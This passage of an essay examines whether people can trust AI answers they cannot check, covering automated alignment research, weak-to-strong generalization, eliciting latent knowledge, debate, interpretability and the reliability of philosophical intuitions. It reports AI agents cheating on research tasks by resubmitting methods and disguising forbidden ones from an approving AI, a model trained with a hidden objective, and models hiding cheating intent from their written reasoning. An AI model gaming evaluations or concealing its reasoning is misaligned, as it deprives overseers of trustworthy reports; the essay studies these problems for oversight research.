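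Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods that the agents proposed, or 2.4%. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a better score by chance. In others, agents imitated the tests in their training data or tried to disguise a forbidden method from the AI that approved their proposals. The study reported none of the cheating methods as successes. However, Claude Opus 4.8 made the final decision on whether an agent had cheated, and the agents ran on the same model, so the 2.4% leaves out any cheating that the model failed to recognise in its own work. They add that their agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

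Their last experiment is close to the example of a developer asking its current model about the next one. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data, and the best one raised the early version's score on the Petri audit to 65%. The released Opus 4.8, which had the full alignment training, scores 72%.

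This is an impressive result for about 2,400 training examples, but the audit covered only the ten kinds of misbehaviour, and Sonnet 5 was working to improve its score on that audit. Anthropic cautions that audits like Petri are only proxies for real-world misbehaviour, and that nobody tested whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. The first version of the study was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures, meaning those researchers already know how to measure.

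Chen and colleagues cite Bowkis and colleagues and largely agree with them. They chose these problems partly because tests set in advance could show whether a method works, rather than people's open-ended judgment. Premise 2 is false when the question is whether a method improves a model's score on a hidden test. But people still have to judge whether a model with a high score is safe.

### Research without a score

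When agents had to use judgment themselves, they did much worse. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS. One paper was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data given to a tabular model no longer resembles what it has learned. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of credit to run the model, and additional credit for experiments. An author of the original paper then graded the agent's paper like a conference submission.

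Both graders rejected the papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did all the engineering, which most of the people Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had not expected. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken software and ran hundreds of experiments, but their judgment was poor. The agent studying personas planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration and settled on an approach after only five. Both agents gave up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, on the basis of small experiments, and used less than half of their credit for thinking.

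The agent working on tables made an error that would be especially worrying in safety research. It tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no internal signal would. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this "a huge leap". An AI would make the same leap if it tried a few ways of detecting a scheming model, found nothing, and reported that the model wasn't scheming.

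The agents also had AI reviewers, including a copy of the model that saw only the finished paper. In about fifteen rounds of revision, that copy never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. But both papers were bad, and Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that the AI reviewer might reject any paper, so these results don't show that an AI could check the research.

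Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written them, and had already chosen their own approaches to the same questions. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed in much the same ways. They plan to try newer models, which may well do better. They found no significant cheating. If anything, the agents were too ready to abandon exciting claims for dull negative ones, so AI research doesn't always oversell its results.

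The graders could easily tell that the papers were bad, which counts against premise 2 for now. But they had spent months working on the same questions. People won't have that experience if AI systems do the research for them, and they would need it most to judge work better than their own.

### Whether people would recognise a solution

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, doubts that people can judge alignment research even when humans produce it. In remarks that Carlsmith quotes, he says that people have argued for ten years over whether to believe him or Paul Christiano about alignment. They still can't tell who is right, though both men are human and, in his view, honest. He thinks people would do even worse with an AI, which may be lying and may think in quite alien ways.

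Carlsmith takes the disagreement seriously and thinks it raises the question of who counts as a top expert in alignment. But he notes that people could ask this about any science, since some people reject evolution and biologists make progress anyway. Alignment is also a young field. To automate the research, people have to recognise work as good as the best humans do, and then have AI systems do a great deal of it. They can do this without first deciding who is right, just as philosophers often agree that a paper is excellent while disagreeing about its conclusion.

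That last point helps show how people could train a good research AI, but it doesn't help a developer that has to act on a conclusion. If Yudkowsky and Christiano each wrote an excellent report on whether to release a model and reached opposite verdicts, the developer still wouldn't know what to do. Carlsmith sees the amount of disagreement about conceptual questions as a reason for pessimism. His plan depends on experiments gradually settling more of those questions, as they sometimes have as AI has improved.

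John Wentworth, who wrote *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, doubts that researchers can rely so heavily on experiments. He gave Carlsmith an example from biology. When he looked up how long brain cells take to reabsorb certain chemical signals, some sources said about one millisecond and others about ten. He thinks the first figure is actually the time the chemical takes to drift out of the gap between cells. Someone who trusted only experiments could repeat both measurements, get the same two numbers and attribute the difference to the complexity of biology. Wentworth expects that some alignment experiments also fail to measure what researchers think they do.

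Carlsmith replied that coming up with this explanation takes conceptual thinking, but once somebody had suggested it, biologists could test it instead of relying on thinking alone. Wentworth answered that this works only when the AI suggests something. He can usually check a missing idea that an AI names, but not its assurance that nothing is missing, and the same is true of bugs in a program. Language models have already approved his work without mentioning that it was confused.

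Carlsmith thinks the same problem affects biology and the development of more capable AI, so companies will have strong commercial reasons to solve it. Wentworth roughly agrees, but warns that the methods that solve it might produce AI systems quite unlike today's, which would make current plans a poor guide. Commercial pressure may also lead companies to solve less of the problem than safety requires. A company can profit from an AI that misses one important idea in ten, because the company can correct most mistakes later. Carlsmith similarly says that people can try again after a failed training run, but may not be able to after a mistake in the case for a model's safety.

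### The report on the next model

When a developer's current model produces a report that the next model is safe to release, the developer's staff can still check much of it. They can repeat the experiments, run tests that the current model has never seen and ask which results depend on the same assumption. But they can't confirm in these ways that the report leaves nothing out. So the argument for distrust does apply to the report's conclusion, and it doesn't seem absurd to say that the developer shouldn't release a potentially catastrophic model mainly on another AI's recommendation.

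A report that the next model was dangerous would be easier for the developer to check. The current model could provide a conversation in which the next one lied or tried to disable its monitoring, and staff could try to reproduce it. Carlsmith expects automated research to be useful for finding evidence of danger even if the rest of the plan fails. A developer could therefore use AI research extensively while distrusting its reassurances. It could have many AI systems search for problems and treat each problem that staff confirm as a reason to wait.

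At some point, the AI systems will stop finding problems, and the developer will have to decide how strongly that suggests there are none left. To test this, the developer could plant flaws in some models, much as researchers plant errors to test human reviewers. If the AI systems found 45 out of 50, then finding nothing in the next model would be fairly good evidence that it has no flaws of those kinds. But the next model will be more capable than any before it, so it is the most likely to have a flaw that nobody at the company had thought of.

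## Extending trust from checked answers to unchecked ones

People could test an AI on questions they can check and hope that its record also applies to questions they can't. If it does, the argument for distrusting answers that people can't check fails in every field, because people could use an AI's record in mathematics to judge its answers in philosophy.

A record on checked answers sometimes clearly carries over to unchecked ones. Suppose an AI answers 10,000 questions in number theory, and mathematicians choose 300 of the answers at random and verify them in Lean. If all 300 are right, the mathematicians can be fairly confident that fewer than 1% of the others are wrong. The AI had no way of knowing which answers they would choose. So the argument has little force against answers that merely happened to go unchecked. It has more force when the question is whether totalism or a critical-level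 theory is true, because nobody could have included that question in the sample. To apply the record there, people have to assume that the AI handles such questions as well as it handles the others.

### Choosing the rules of reasoning

Carl Shulman, a researcher known for detailed scenarios of a world with superhuman AI, has suggested a way to support that assumption. As Bentham's Bulldog describes the plan, developers would train several superintelligent AIs to form beliefs by different rules. One AI might rely heavily on intuitions and another hardly at all, or they might differ in how much fit with the data they would give up for a simpler theory. The developers would score them on mathematics, physical science and forecasting, then put the philosophical questions to whichever did best.

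Shulman explained the idea himself in a 2024 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours. Scientists have already tested some such rules on each other. For example, perhaps half of the studies in leading journals give the same result when repeated. That share is much higher when the journal commits to publishing studies based on their plans, before anyone has seen the results. Researchers could test many such rules on AIs and measure which ones make the answers more accurate. Shulman would also train an AI to deceive people while obeying the rules, and keep improving the rules until the AI failed. If that worked on every kind of question, premise 1 would be false, because the AI could no longer argue persuasively for wrong answers.

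But two sets of rules can give the same answers to every question that people can check and different answers to the rest. Suppose AI A always accepts the simplest theory that fits the evidence. AI B does the same, except that on questions of value it lets firm intuitions about particular cases outweigh simplicity. The tests in mathematics, physics and forecasting contain no questions of value, so if A gets 9,400 out of 10,000 questions right, B gets the same 9,400 right.

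The government with the long-term plans then asks both AIs which theory of population ethics to follow. A recommends totalism, because adding up everyone's welfare is about as simple as a theory can be. B recommends a critical-level theory, because it gives more weight to the common intuition that a huge number of barely worthwhile lives is not better than a smaller number of very good ones. Test scores can't help the government choose between them, because both sets of rules pass every test equally often. The ratio in the odds formula is therefore 1, and the odds stay the same no matter how many more questions the AIs answer.

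Shulman partly anticipates this, since he wants the rules to be as few and as simple as possible. Otherwise somebody could tailor the rules to get the answers they want, in the extreme case by writing a "rule" that lists the desired answer to every question. Physicists also rely on simplicity. A theory on which stars stop existing once they are too far away to see fits every possible observation, but physicists reject it because it adds a pointless exception to laws that work everywhere else. One reader made a related argument in the comments on the essay by Bentham's Bulldog on Forethought's website, saying that people are confident about those stars because of well-tested physics, not because philosophers thought hard about them.

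Simplicity seems to favour A, which has no exception. But a defender of B could say that intuitions about cases are evidence in ethics, much as observations are evidence in physics. On that view, B means following the evidence everywhere, and A makes an exception for questions about value, where it leaves out some of the evidence. So people can't decide which set of rules is simpler until they have answered another philosophical question, whether intuitions are evidence.

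Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges that good reasoning about verifiable questions may differ from good reasoning about unverifiable ones, and that an AI may need the right moral intuitions to begin with, but argues that if this plan doesn't produce AIs that are good at philosophy, it is hard to see how people could be assured that any AI had the right answers. Another commenter on Forethought's site thought this gave up too soon, because people can
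 consider whether the AIs' basic rules seem plausible in themselves, as well as extrapolating from test scores. Someone suggested testing the AIs on philosophical questions that people are already confident they can answer. The commenter liked this better but thought it avoided the question of what method people should use to decide which answers are right.

Judging the rules for plausibility helps. If people choose a one-sentence rule before anyone has worked out what it implies about population ethics, an AI has much less opportunity to persuade them than if it writes a long argument for a conclusion. It would be better if they wrote the rules themselves, since an AI that proposed a rule might already have worked out its implications. But philosophers would still disagree about B's exception and would have to argue about it. People could use the test scores to rule out many bad ways of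 reasoning, but not to choose among the ones that philosophers seriously disagree about.

Shulman also suggests a harder test, giving an AI only the data available in 1900 and seeing whether it can forecast quantum mechanics. Like philosophy, that would require judgment about inconclusive evidence, so success would be more encouraging than a high score on ordinary physics problems. But researchers can score the test only because experiments later settled the matter, and A and B would still do equally well on it.

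### From easy questions to hard ones

Even if people agreed on the rules, they would need reason to think the AI keeps following them on questions nobody can grade. Carlsmith suggests studying how AIs behave as questions get harder. Suppose physicists can check problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not level 3. They could train an AI on level 1 and test it on level 2. If it does well, they have some evidence that it would also do well on level 3.

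In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI started a line of experiments on a closely related problem. They introduced the set-up that Anthropic's agents later worked on, in which a strong model learns from a weaker one's answers. They trained a model about as capable as GPT-2, had it label new questions, often wrongly, and then trained GPT-4 on those labels. GPT-4 could have learned to copy the weak model's mistakes, but on language tasks it typically recovered about half of the gap between the weak model's performance and GPT-4's performance when trained on correct answers. For example, if the weak model got 60% right and GPT-4 got 90% after training on correct answers, GPT-4 would get about 75% after training on the weak model's labels.

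Burns and colleagues suggest that this happens because the strong model can already do the task and the teacher only has to bring out that ability. When they also rewarded GPT-4 for confident answers, which let it give different answers from its teacher more often, it recovered nearly 80% of the gap. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to use flawed human judgments to get right answers from an AI.

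The method worked much less well on predicting which of two ChatGPT responses people would prefer, although this task is closer to judging advice than most of the others. With extra training on the responses themselves, and with training stopped at the ideal moment, the strong model recovered 30 to 40% of the gap. Finding that moment requires the correct answers, so supervisors without them couldn't count on recovering even that much. The research group EleutherAI later tried several ways of improving the results and found that only the confidence reward showed possible signs of helping consistently. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a theoretical analysis, traces the main limits to the weak teacher and to what the training rewards. The teacher needs to be well calibrated, and a strong model that trains too long on the teacher's labels starts to learn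 the teacher's errors. In population ethics the teachers would be human philosophers, and nobody knows how well calibrated they are.

Later studies have tested the step from easy to hard questions more directly, with mixed results. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) ranked the questions in six datasets by how hard thousands of language models found them. They split each dataset into ten levels, trained models on one level at a time and tested them on the others. Training helped less as the gap between levels grew, and sometimes made a model worse. The models were small, with at most 14 billion parameters, and they learned by imitating answers. Kordi and colleagues also mention earlier work in which models trained only on easy questions did almost as well on hard questions as models trained on hard ones.

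They also found that the questions people consider hard often differ from those that are hard for models. In one set of mathematics problems, those with more reasoning steps tended to be harder for models, with a correlation of 0.49. In another, the correlation was −0.08, practically zero. This complicates Carlsmith's test, because physicists would probably sort its problems by how hard they are for physicists. A step from level 2 to level 3 that looks small to them could be large for the AI, or the reverse.

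Unchecked questions may also differ from checked ones in kind, not just in difficulty. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) reports that most methods of training models on small problems also improved their performance on larger ones in the same form. Models found it harder to apply a procedure to a problem presented in another form, though training on data in the right order helped a good deal. If models have trouble recognising the same problem in a different form, good results in physics are weak evidence of how well they answer ethical questions, which may not be the same kind of problem at all.

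Bowkis and colleagues point out a more basic difficulty. In their example, developers want an AI that can design experiments to reveal whether a model is honest, so they train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests. The two tasks seem similar, and the skill might well transfer. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty, the AI has learned to predict the wrong thing, and the developers can't find this out by grading its new designs, because they couldn't grade such designs in the first place. They would need either another way to judge the designs or a theory of generalisation good enough to predict the result, and nobody has such a theory yet.

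### Reporting the truth and predicting belief

An AI can also do well on levels 1 and 2 because it has learned to give whichever answer its trainers would believe, which would make it unreliable on level 3. This was Christiano's worry about inaccessible information. He developed it with Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu (2021) in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a report on how to get an AI to tell people what it knows.

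In their main example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault, which its owners watch through a camera. A thief could steal the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The AI predicts events in the vault well enough to represent that the diamond is gone, so the owners train a second system, a reporter, to answer questions about what the AI knows. A good reporter would translate the AI's knowledge into words, while a bad one would work out what a person watching the camera would believe and say that. As with the questions about Alice's thoughts, the owners can't tell the two apart by testing them on cases where the owners know what happened.

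Christiano, Cotra and Xu considered many training methods and looked for a plausible way each could still produce the bad reporter. For example, the owners could favour the simpler reporter. But as the AI becomes more sophisticated, its knowledge becomes harder to translate, while predicting what a person would believe stays about as complicated as before. So beyond some point this method might favour the bad reporter. They found no method that they were confident would work in the worst case. This doesn't mean that training usually produces the bad reporter, and systems may tend to learn honest translation.

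Burns and colleagues warn that their own results may look too good for the same reason. GPT-4 had not learned to predict the mistakes of its GPT-2-level teacher, so it could not easily imitate that teacher, but future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think. Many of the test questions also resembled material GPT-4 had already seen with the right answers, whereas a superhuman AI's training text would contain no superhuman answers about population ethics.

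On some views of ethics, the difference between reporting the truth and predicting belief partly disappears. If moral truths are facts about what people would value after ideal reflection, an AI that correctly predicted those values would be telling the truth. Bentham's Bulldog thinks such facts would be easier for an AI to discover. But training on people's approval rewards only what they find convincing after reading an AI's essay, which can be very different from what they would value after ideal reflection. Bentham's Bulldog also notes that people can't verify whether moral truths are facts of this kind.

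### Debate

Scalable oversight, which uses AI to help people judge AI answers better, would reduce the number of questions that people cannot check. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two AIs argue for opposite answers and a person decides who won. The three hoped that lying would be harder than exposing a lie. They were also optimistic because, in theory, a judge who can only do quick checks can confirm answers to problems in NP with one adviser's help, but can decide any problem in PSPACE with two perfect debaters. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP.

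*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023) had human judges answer questions about long stories that they couldn't read. The judges were right 84% of the time when two people who could read the story argued for different answers, and 74% of the time when they heard from only one person, who argued for the right answer half the time. Just over half of the errors with a single adviser occurred because the adviser hid the relevant evidence, and a more skilled adviser would hide it better. Almost half of the errors in debates came from the honest debater's mistakes, and more skilled debaters would make fewer of these.

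People could benefit from more persuasive AIs if those AIs argued against each other, which is the reverse of what premise 1 would lead people to expect. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) found some support for this. With AI debaters, human judges got 88% of the questions right, compared with 60% without any help, and judges that were weaker language models went from 48% to 76%. Training the debaters to be more persuasive improved the judges' accuracy.

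These judges had an important advantage because the debaters could quote from the text that the answer depended on, and a computer confirmed that the quotations were genuine. When Google DeepMind researchers tried debate in 2024 on questions where the debaters had no text that the judges couldn't see, it usually still beat a single adviser, but judges didn't consistently do better with it than when they answered alone. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), research on weak models judging strong ones shows that oversight works in some conditions but breaks down when the gap in ability becomes too large.

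Carlsmith gives an example of a gap that looks too large. Suppose a huge team of ordinary online workers has to judge new research in string theory. Their managers split the task into small pieces and have AIs debate each one in front of them. The workers still seem unlikely to judge the research correctly, and string theorists might be in the same position when judging a superhuman AI. Carlsmith is more hopeful about judging work at the level of top human experts, which is all his plan needs at first.

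### A flaw that neither side can find

Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano (2020) found another problem, which they called obfuscated arguments, when they had people debate physics questions. A dishonest debater could make an argument so long that the honest debater couldn't find the error in it, despite knowing there was one.

Suppose an argument has 100 steps, one of them is false, and all of them look equally plausible. The honest debater can challenge one step, but has only a 1% chance of choosing the false one. In the other 99% of cases, the judge examines a correct step and the dishonest debater wins. The judge could reject every long argument in which the opponent claims to suspect an error they can't locate, but then honest debaters could never win with long arguments either. The dishonest debater doesn't need to know where the error is, so a flawed argument can win even if the AI is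 trying only to win and has no plan to hide anything.

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras (2025) proposed a version called prover-estimator debate to deal with this. One AI, the prover, breaks its claim into steps, and the other, the estimator, gives each step a probability of being true. The prover then picks a step and says whether its probability is too high or too low, and they debate that step next. If the estimator gives each of the 100 steps a 99% chance and the steps are independent, the chance that all of them are true is 37%. So the estimator can cast doubt on the conclusion without finding the error. If the prover doesn't know where the error is either, it can't easily show that any of the probabilities is wrong.

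Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proved that an honest debater can win this kind of debate without much more computing power than its opponent. The proof requires the honest debater's arguments to be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the steps don't change the probability of the conclusion much. The argument with 100 steps is very unstable, because raising each step's chance of being true from 99% to 99.9% raises the conclusion's chance from 37% to 90%. Hardly any judge could tell a 99% chance from a 99.9% chance. Nobody knows how many of the true answers people care about have stable arguments.

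Stability might be less of a problem in philosophy than in science, because many philosophical arguments are short. If an argument has five independent steps and each has an 80% chance of being true, the conclusion has a 33% chance. Raising the chance for each step to 85% raises the conclusion's chance only to 44%. But at the end of the debate, the judge still has to estimate the probability of a claim such as "adding a worthwhile life never makes the world worse". Philosophers have disagreed about that claim for decades, and further debate won't give the judge a way to look up the answer.

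Bowkis and colleagues, who include Irving, expect the same trouble with methods that split a question into parts, because some parts will still require judgments on which experts disagree. They also note that existing methods can't properly recombine parts whose errors are related. Splitting a question still helps if people judge the parts more reliably than the whole, but they consider it an open question how often this is true.

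### Grading the next generation

If debates don't improve human judgment enough, better judges might help. Bentham's Bulldog hopes to get them by having human philosophers grade AIs that then grade their successors, which the essay calls an escalating ladder. At each step, the graders would assess the quality of the reasoning rather than whether they agreed with the conclusion, although a sufficiently absurd conclusion would count against the reasoning.

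The proposal depends on graders being able to recognise better philosophy than they can produce. That is plausible at the lowest levels, since many people who could never have written Derek Parfit's books on ethics can tell that the books are very good. A commenter on Forethought's site thought it far from obvious that people can do this in general. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that the ability might give out at some level but would find it a bit surprising if it did so abruptly.

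It could also fail gradually, without anyone on the ladder noticing. If human philosophers slightly overrate elegant arguments, AIs trained on their grades will write more elegant arguments and probably also learn to value elegance more, since they learn from those grades what good philosophy is. They will pass this preference on when they grade the next generation. After ten generations, the AIs might write impressive arguments and rate each other very highly while being further from the truth than the philosophers who started the process. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) makes the general point that AI graders can replace human judgment only to the extent that their evidence is valid and independent, and it lists collusion between the systems that produce answers and those that verify them among the dangers.

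Bentham's Bulldog suggests building several ladders and trusting the answers on which they converge. How much their agreement would show depends on how different the ladders are. Ten ladders that start from the same language model and the same philosophers would probably agree because they share assumptions, some of which could be false. A more informative test would have Kantians start one ladder and utilitarians another, ideally with models trained on different text. If their AIs eventually agreed about population ethics, at least one side would have changed its view, which would be some evidence that the reasoning had changed it. However, both might have moved towards whatever is most persuasive. Bentham's Bulldog also admits that the ladders might never converge, because the ideal Kantian may be neither a better nor a worse philosopher than the ideal utilitarian.

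Researchers could test the method in mathematics, where they can check the final results. Mathematicians would grade the first generation's proofs by reading them, and each generation would then grade the next, all without using Lean. Researchers would then run the last generation's proofs through Lean. If most of them failed, people would have good reason not to try the method in philosophy. If nearly all of them passed, that would be the best available evidence that graders can pass good standards on to later generations. But mathematicians agree about what a good proof is, so the first generation would start from a much better standard than philosophers could give it.

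### Looking inside the system

People could also try to find out whether the AI is telling them what it believes. Carlsmith points out that if people had good enough tools for seeing what an AI is trying to do, they could have strong evidence that it was doing its best to help, even if they couldn't evaluate its work. Weaker tools that ruled out only some kinds of deception would also be useful.

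Interpretability research, which studies a model's internal workings, has had some success in detecting hidden objectives. In 2025, Anthropic described an exercise in which researchers secretly trained a model to do whatever it predicted a flawed grading system would reward, such as adding chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong. Four teams then tried to discover what was wrong with the model. The three that could examine its internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to it, failed. The model was an older one and its objective was planted deliberately, but optimisation pressure might create a very similar objective by accident.

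Researchers have also tried to read a model's knowledge from its internal activity. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Alex Mallen and colleagues (2023) trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name Bob appeared in the question. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier, to pick out the true answers from that activity. When the question mentioned Bob and the model answered wrongly, the best probe recovered 89% of the gap between the model's untruthful and truthful performance. The probe also carried over fairly well to questions harder than any in its own training, where it recovered 75%. But on all of these questions the truth was also what a well-informed person would believe, so the experiment can't show whether the probe would find the truth or that person's belief in a superhuman AI.

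Many recent models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and people or other AIs can read it. This is useful only if the reasoning shows what led to the answer. In another 2025 study, Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the options. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, compared with 39% for DeepSeek's R1. OpenAI found in the same year that optimisation pressure can also undermine this check, because training a model not to write down its intention to cheat can teach it to hide the intention and keep cheating.

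Developers can avoid penalising what a model writes in its reasoning, but later models might still do more of their reasoning without writing it down. People would then have to rely more on probes and similar tools as the answers become harder to judge.

In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Shulman described how good tools of this kind might settle political disputes. Computer scientists on the left and on the right would each train their own AI to make accurate predictions, find the part of it that represents what is actually happening in the world, and read off the answer. If the rival groups' AIs all gave the same answer, even people who couldn't follow the technical details would have a reason to believe it. This could work well for questions such as whether a policy reduced crime, because an AI needs to represent the facts about crime to predict it. But to predict what people will say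 and do about population ethics, an AI needs to represent what they believe, and it may not need to represent which theory is true.

Even a perfect lie detector could not show that an AI's sincere answers are true. Burns and colleagues distinguish an honest model, which reports what it believes, from a truthful one, whose reports are true. Suppose the government with the long-term plans were certain that its AI sincerely believes in totalism. That would rule out deliberate manipulation, which is a large part of what people fear from a superhuman adviser. In engineering, the government could then rely on the AI's record of being right when it is sincere, but the AI has no such record in population ethics. Another developer's AI might believe in a critical-level theory just as sincerely.

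## Testing whether philosophy is a special case

If an AI has no track record in population ethics because of something peculiar to philosophy, people could distrust its philosophical answers and still take its advice about everything else. Anyone who defends this narrow distrust has to say what is peculiar about philosophy, and philosophers and AI researchers have suggested at least six possibilities.

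To show that philosophy is a special case, a suggestion must be true of philosophy in general and of nothing else. If it is false of some parts of philosophy, it gives people no reason to distrust those parts. If it is also true of other subjects, the distrust should extend to them.

### Waiting for an outcome

The most obvious suggestion is that philosophy is special because nobody will ever find out whether a view like totalism is true. Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, makes this more precise by comparing philosophy with other kinds of conceptual research. Forecasts about the distant future and safety cases (arguments that a system is safe to deploy) are hard to judge mainly because the evidence arrives too late. People can instead test similar claims, by grading shorter-term or older forecasts or checking how well safety cases have held up for less dangerous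 systems. Carlsmith thinks people never get this kind of feedback in philosophy, especially in ethics. They can learn which views philosophers have come to agree on, but not whether those views are right.

So untestable forecasts and safety cases have similar versions that can be tested, but many philosophical questions apparently don't. The rival governments can test the AI's advice on five-year treaties, even though they can't test a forty-year one. The government with the long-term plans could ask about a village instead of a planet, such as whether it is better to have 100 villagers at welfare 10 or 10,000 at welfare 1. But even if it founded both villages, it would only learn how the villagers fared, which it had assumed from the start, and still wouldn't know which village was better.

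Sometimes people agree on how a choice turns out and still disagree about whether it was right. In Newcomb's problem, a very reliable predictor offers someone two boxes. One contains $1,000. The other contains $1 million if the predictor expected the person to take only that box, and nothing if it expected them to take both. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, people who take only that box get $990,000 on average and people who take both get $11,000. Philosophers on both sides accept these figures, but those who would take both boxes point out that the money is already in place, so taking both always gets them $1,000 more than taking one. A reader commenting on *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* was exasperated by somebody who granted that people who take one box leave richer and still defended taking both. Repeating the game would not change that person's mind,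 because they already accept the result it would show.

Other philosophical claims have been tested against evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on intuition lists general claims that people have found intuitive, including that exactly one line parallel to a given line passes through any point not on that line. Kant thought people could know without experiment that physical space obeys Euclid's geometry, which includes this claim. Physicists have since found that mass curves space, so it doesn't quite obey Euclid's geometry.

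Other subjects also have questions that no outcome can settle, such as whether a different dementia programme would have succeeded sooner. Most of these resemble questions that can be tested, since a health agency can at least compare two smaller programmes. But some don't. No result will show an economist how to weigh savers' interests against borrowers', or show a judge whether a sentence is fair. These seem to be ethical questions that come up in economics and law. If so, the boundary between testable and untestable questions falls within those subjects, and within philosophy too.

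### Calibrating intuitions

Philosophers do have something like data in their judgments about particular cases, which they call intuitions. In a famous case by Edmund Gettier, Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get a certain job and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket. Smith concludes that the person who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith gets the job himself, and he also happens to have ten coins in his pocket. His belief was true and he had good reason for it, but most people judge that he didn't know it. This intuition led many philosophers to give up the theory that knowledge is justified true belief.

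Cummins (1998), in *Reflections on reflective equilibrium*, doubted that philosophers are entitled to use intuitions this way. Reflective equilibrium is the procedure of adjusting theories and intuitions to each other until they fit. Cummins observed that it has the same form as ordinary scientific method, in which a theory must account for the observations, though scientists may dismiss a few as noise. He thought the procedure's apparent authority came from this resemblance.

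But scientists can test their instruments. When Galileo reported mountains on the moon, his opponents could reasonably ask whether the telescope had produced them. Irikefe, in *The Calibration Challenge to Philosophical Intuitions*, quotes Cummins's answer, which was to calibrate the telescope by pointing it at things whose size, shape and distance people already knew. Cummins thought philosophers couldn't calibrate intuition because they have no other way to find out whether Smith knows. If they had a theory good enough to tell them, they would no longer need the intuition. He concluded that philosophers should put no faith in intuition.

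If he was right, philosophers who grade an AI's essays partly by how well the conclusions fit their intuitions don't know how often wrong conclusions pass that test.

The usual reply to Cummins is also that his argument proves too much, because his standard would condemn every source of knowledge. If people may trust a source only after a second source has confirmed that it is reliable, they need a third to confirm the second, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives this reply, along with the general rule that an argument against intuition shows nothing wrong with intuition in particular if it works equally well against perception or memory.

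Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, considered whether perception can be tested without relying on perception. Suppose someone believes there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window. Another person could look, but would be using sight to test sight. They could install a camera, but somebody would have to look at the photographs. They could point out that people who trust their senses make successful predictions, but people use their senses to find out whether a prediction succeeded. Alston thought it plausible that memory, introspection, and deductive and inductive reasoning were in the same position, but said he hadn't established this even for perception. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* adds intuitive reason to the list.

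This is a good reply to Cummins, but it doesn't show that intuition is as well supported as perception. A stick half in water looks bent but feels straight, so people can discover that their eyes have misled them. If the shapes people saw and felt were each drawn at random from ten, they would match only 10% of the time. In fact they nearly always match, which would be a strange coincidence if either sense were unreliable. Irikefe discusses a version of this point by the philosopher Brian Weatherson, who doubted that intuitions divide into kinds that could check each other. Irikefe objects that someone who uses touch to certify sight is still relying on a sense that nobody has certified. That is true, but agreement between two uncertified senses can still be evidence, as long as they could easily have disagreed.

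People's intuitions agree more than philosophers once feared. A 2001 study seemed to show that people from different cultures judge Gettier's cases differently, but later studies failed to replicate it. In one that Irikefe cites, Edouard Machery and colleagues put a similar case to people in 23 countries, and roughly 70 to 90% of them denied that the character had knowledge. But these people all have human minds, so their agreement might come from one shared mistake, just as ten favourable papers about a model might all rest on one false assumption. Researchers can measure whether an intuition is stable and whether the question's wording affects it, but not whether it is true.

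Irikefe thinks philosophers can calibrate some intuitions anyway, by a method that Jonathan Weinberg and colleagues described but did not think anyone could yet carry out. The method is to test an instrument on part of its range, then use a theory of how it works to extend the result to the rest. People judge every day who knows what and who is being cruel, and they are fairly good at it. Irikefe argues that they use the same ability to judge a philosopher's example, provided that the events in it could easily happen. Smith's muddle over the coins meets that condition. Irikefe thinks intuitions deserve much less trust when they are about a machine that teleports people by destroying and copying them, because that could not easily happen. As Machery pointed out, Galileo had tested his telescope on towers, not on the moon, so he had to extrapolate too, and one opponent objected that the telescope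 might behave differently in the sky.

Population ethics is much more like the teleporter case than the coin case, because nobody has everyday practice comparing ten billion good lives with a trillion barely good ones. So even if Irikefe's defence succeeds, philosophers have little reason to trust the intuition that leads some of them to a critical-level theory.

Some philosophers, including Herman Cappelen, argue that philosophers don't rely on intuitions at all. If they're right, philosophers presumably support their conclusions with arguments, so the original worry about a superhuman AI's skill at arguing still applies.

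Intuition therefore differs from perception in the degree to which people can test it. That degree varies a great deal within philosophy, and people in other fields use intuitions too. Mathematicians have relied on them to choose axioms. Linguists ask native speakers whether a sentence sounds grammatical, although the speakers' judgments are a large part of what makes it grammatical.

### Disputes about method

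Wei Dai instead argues that the difference is that people have a much better understanding of how science works than of how philosophy works. He adds that it would be suspicious if the same AI methods turned out to suit both.

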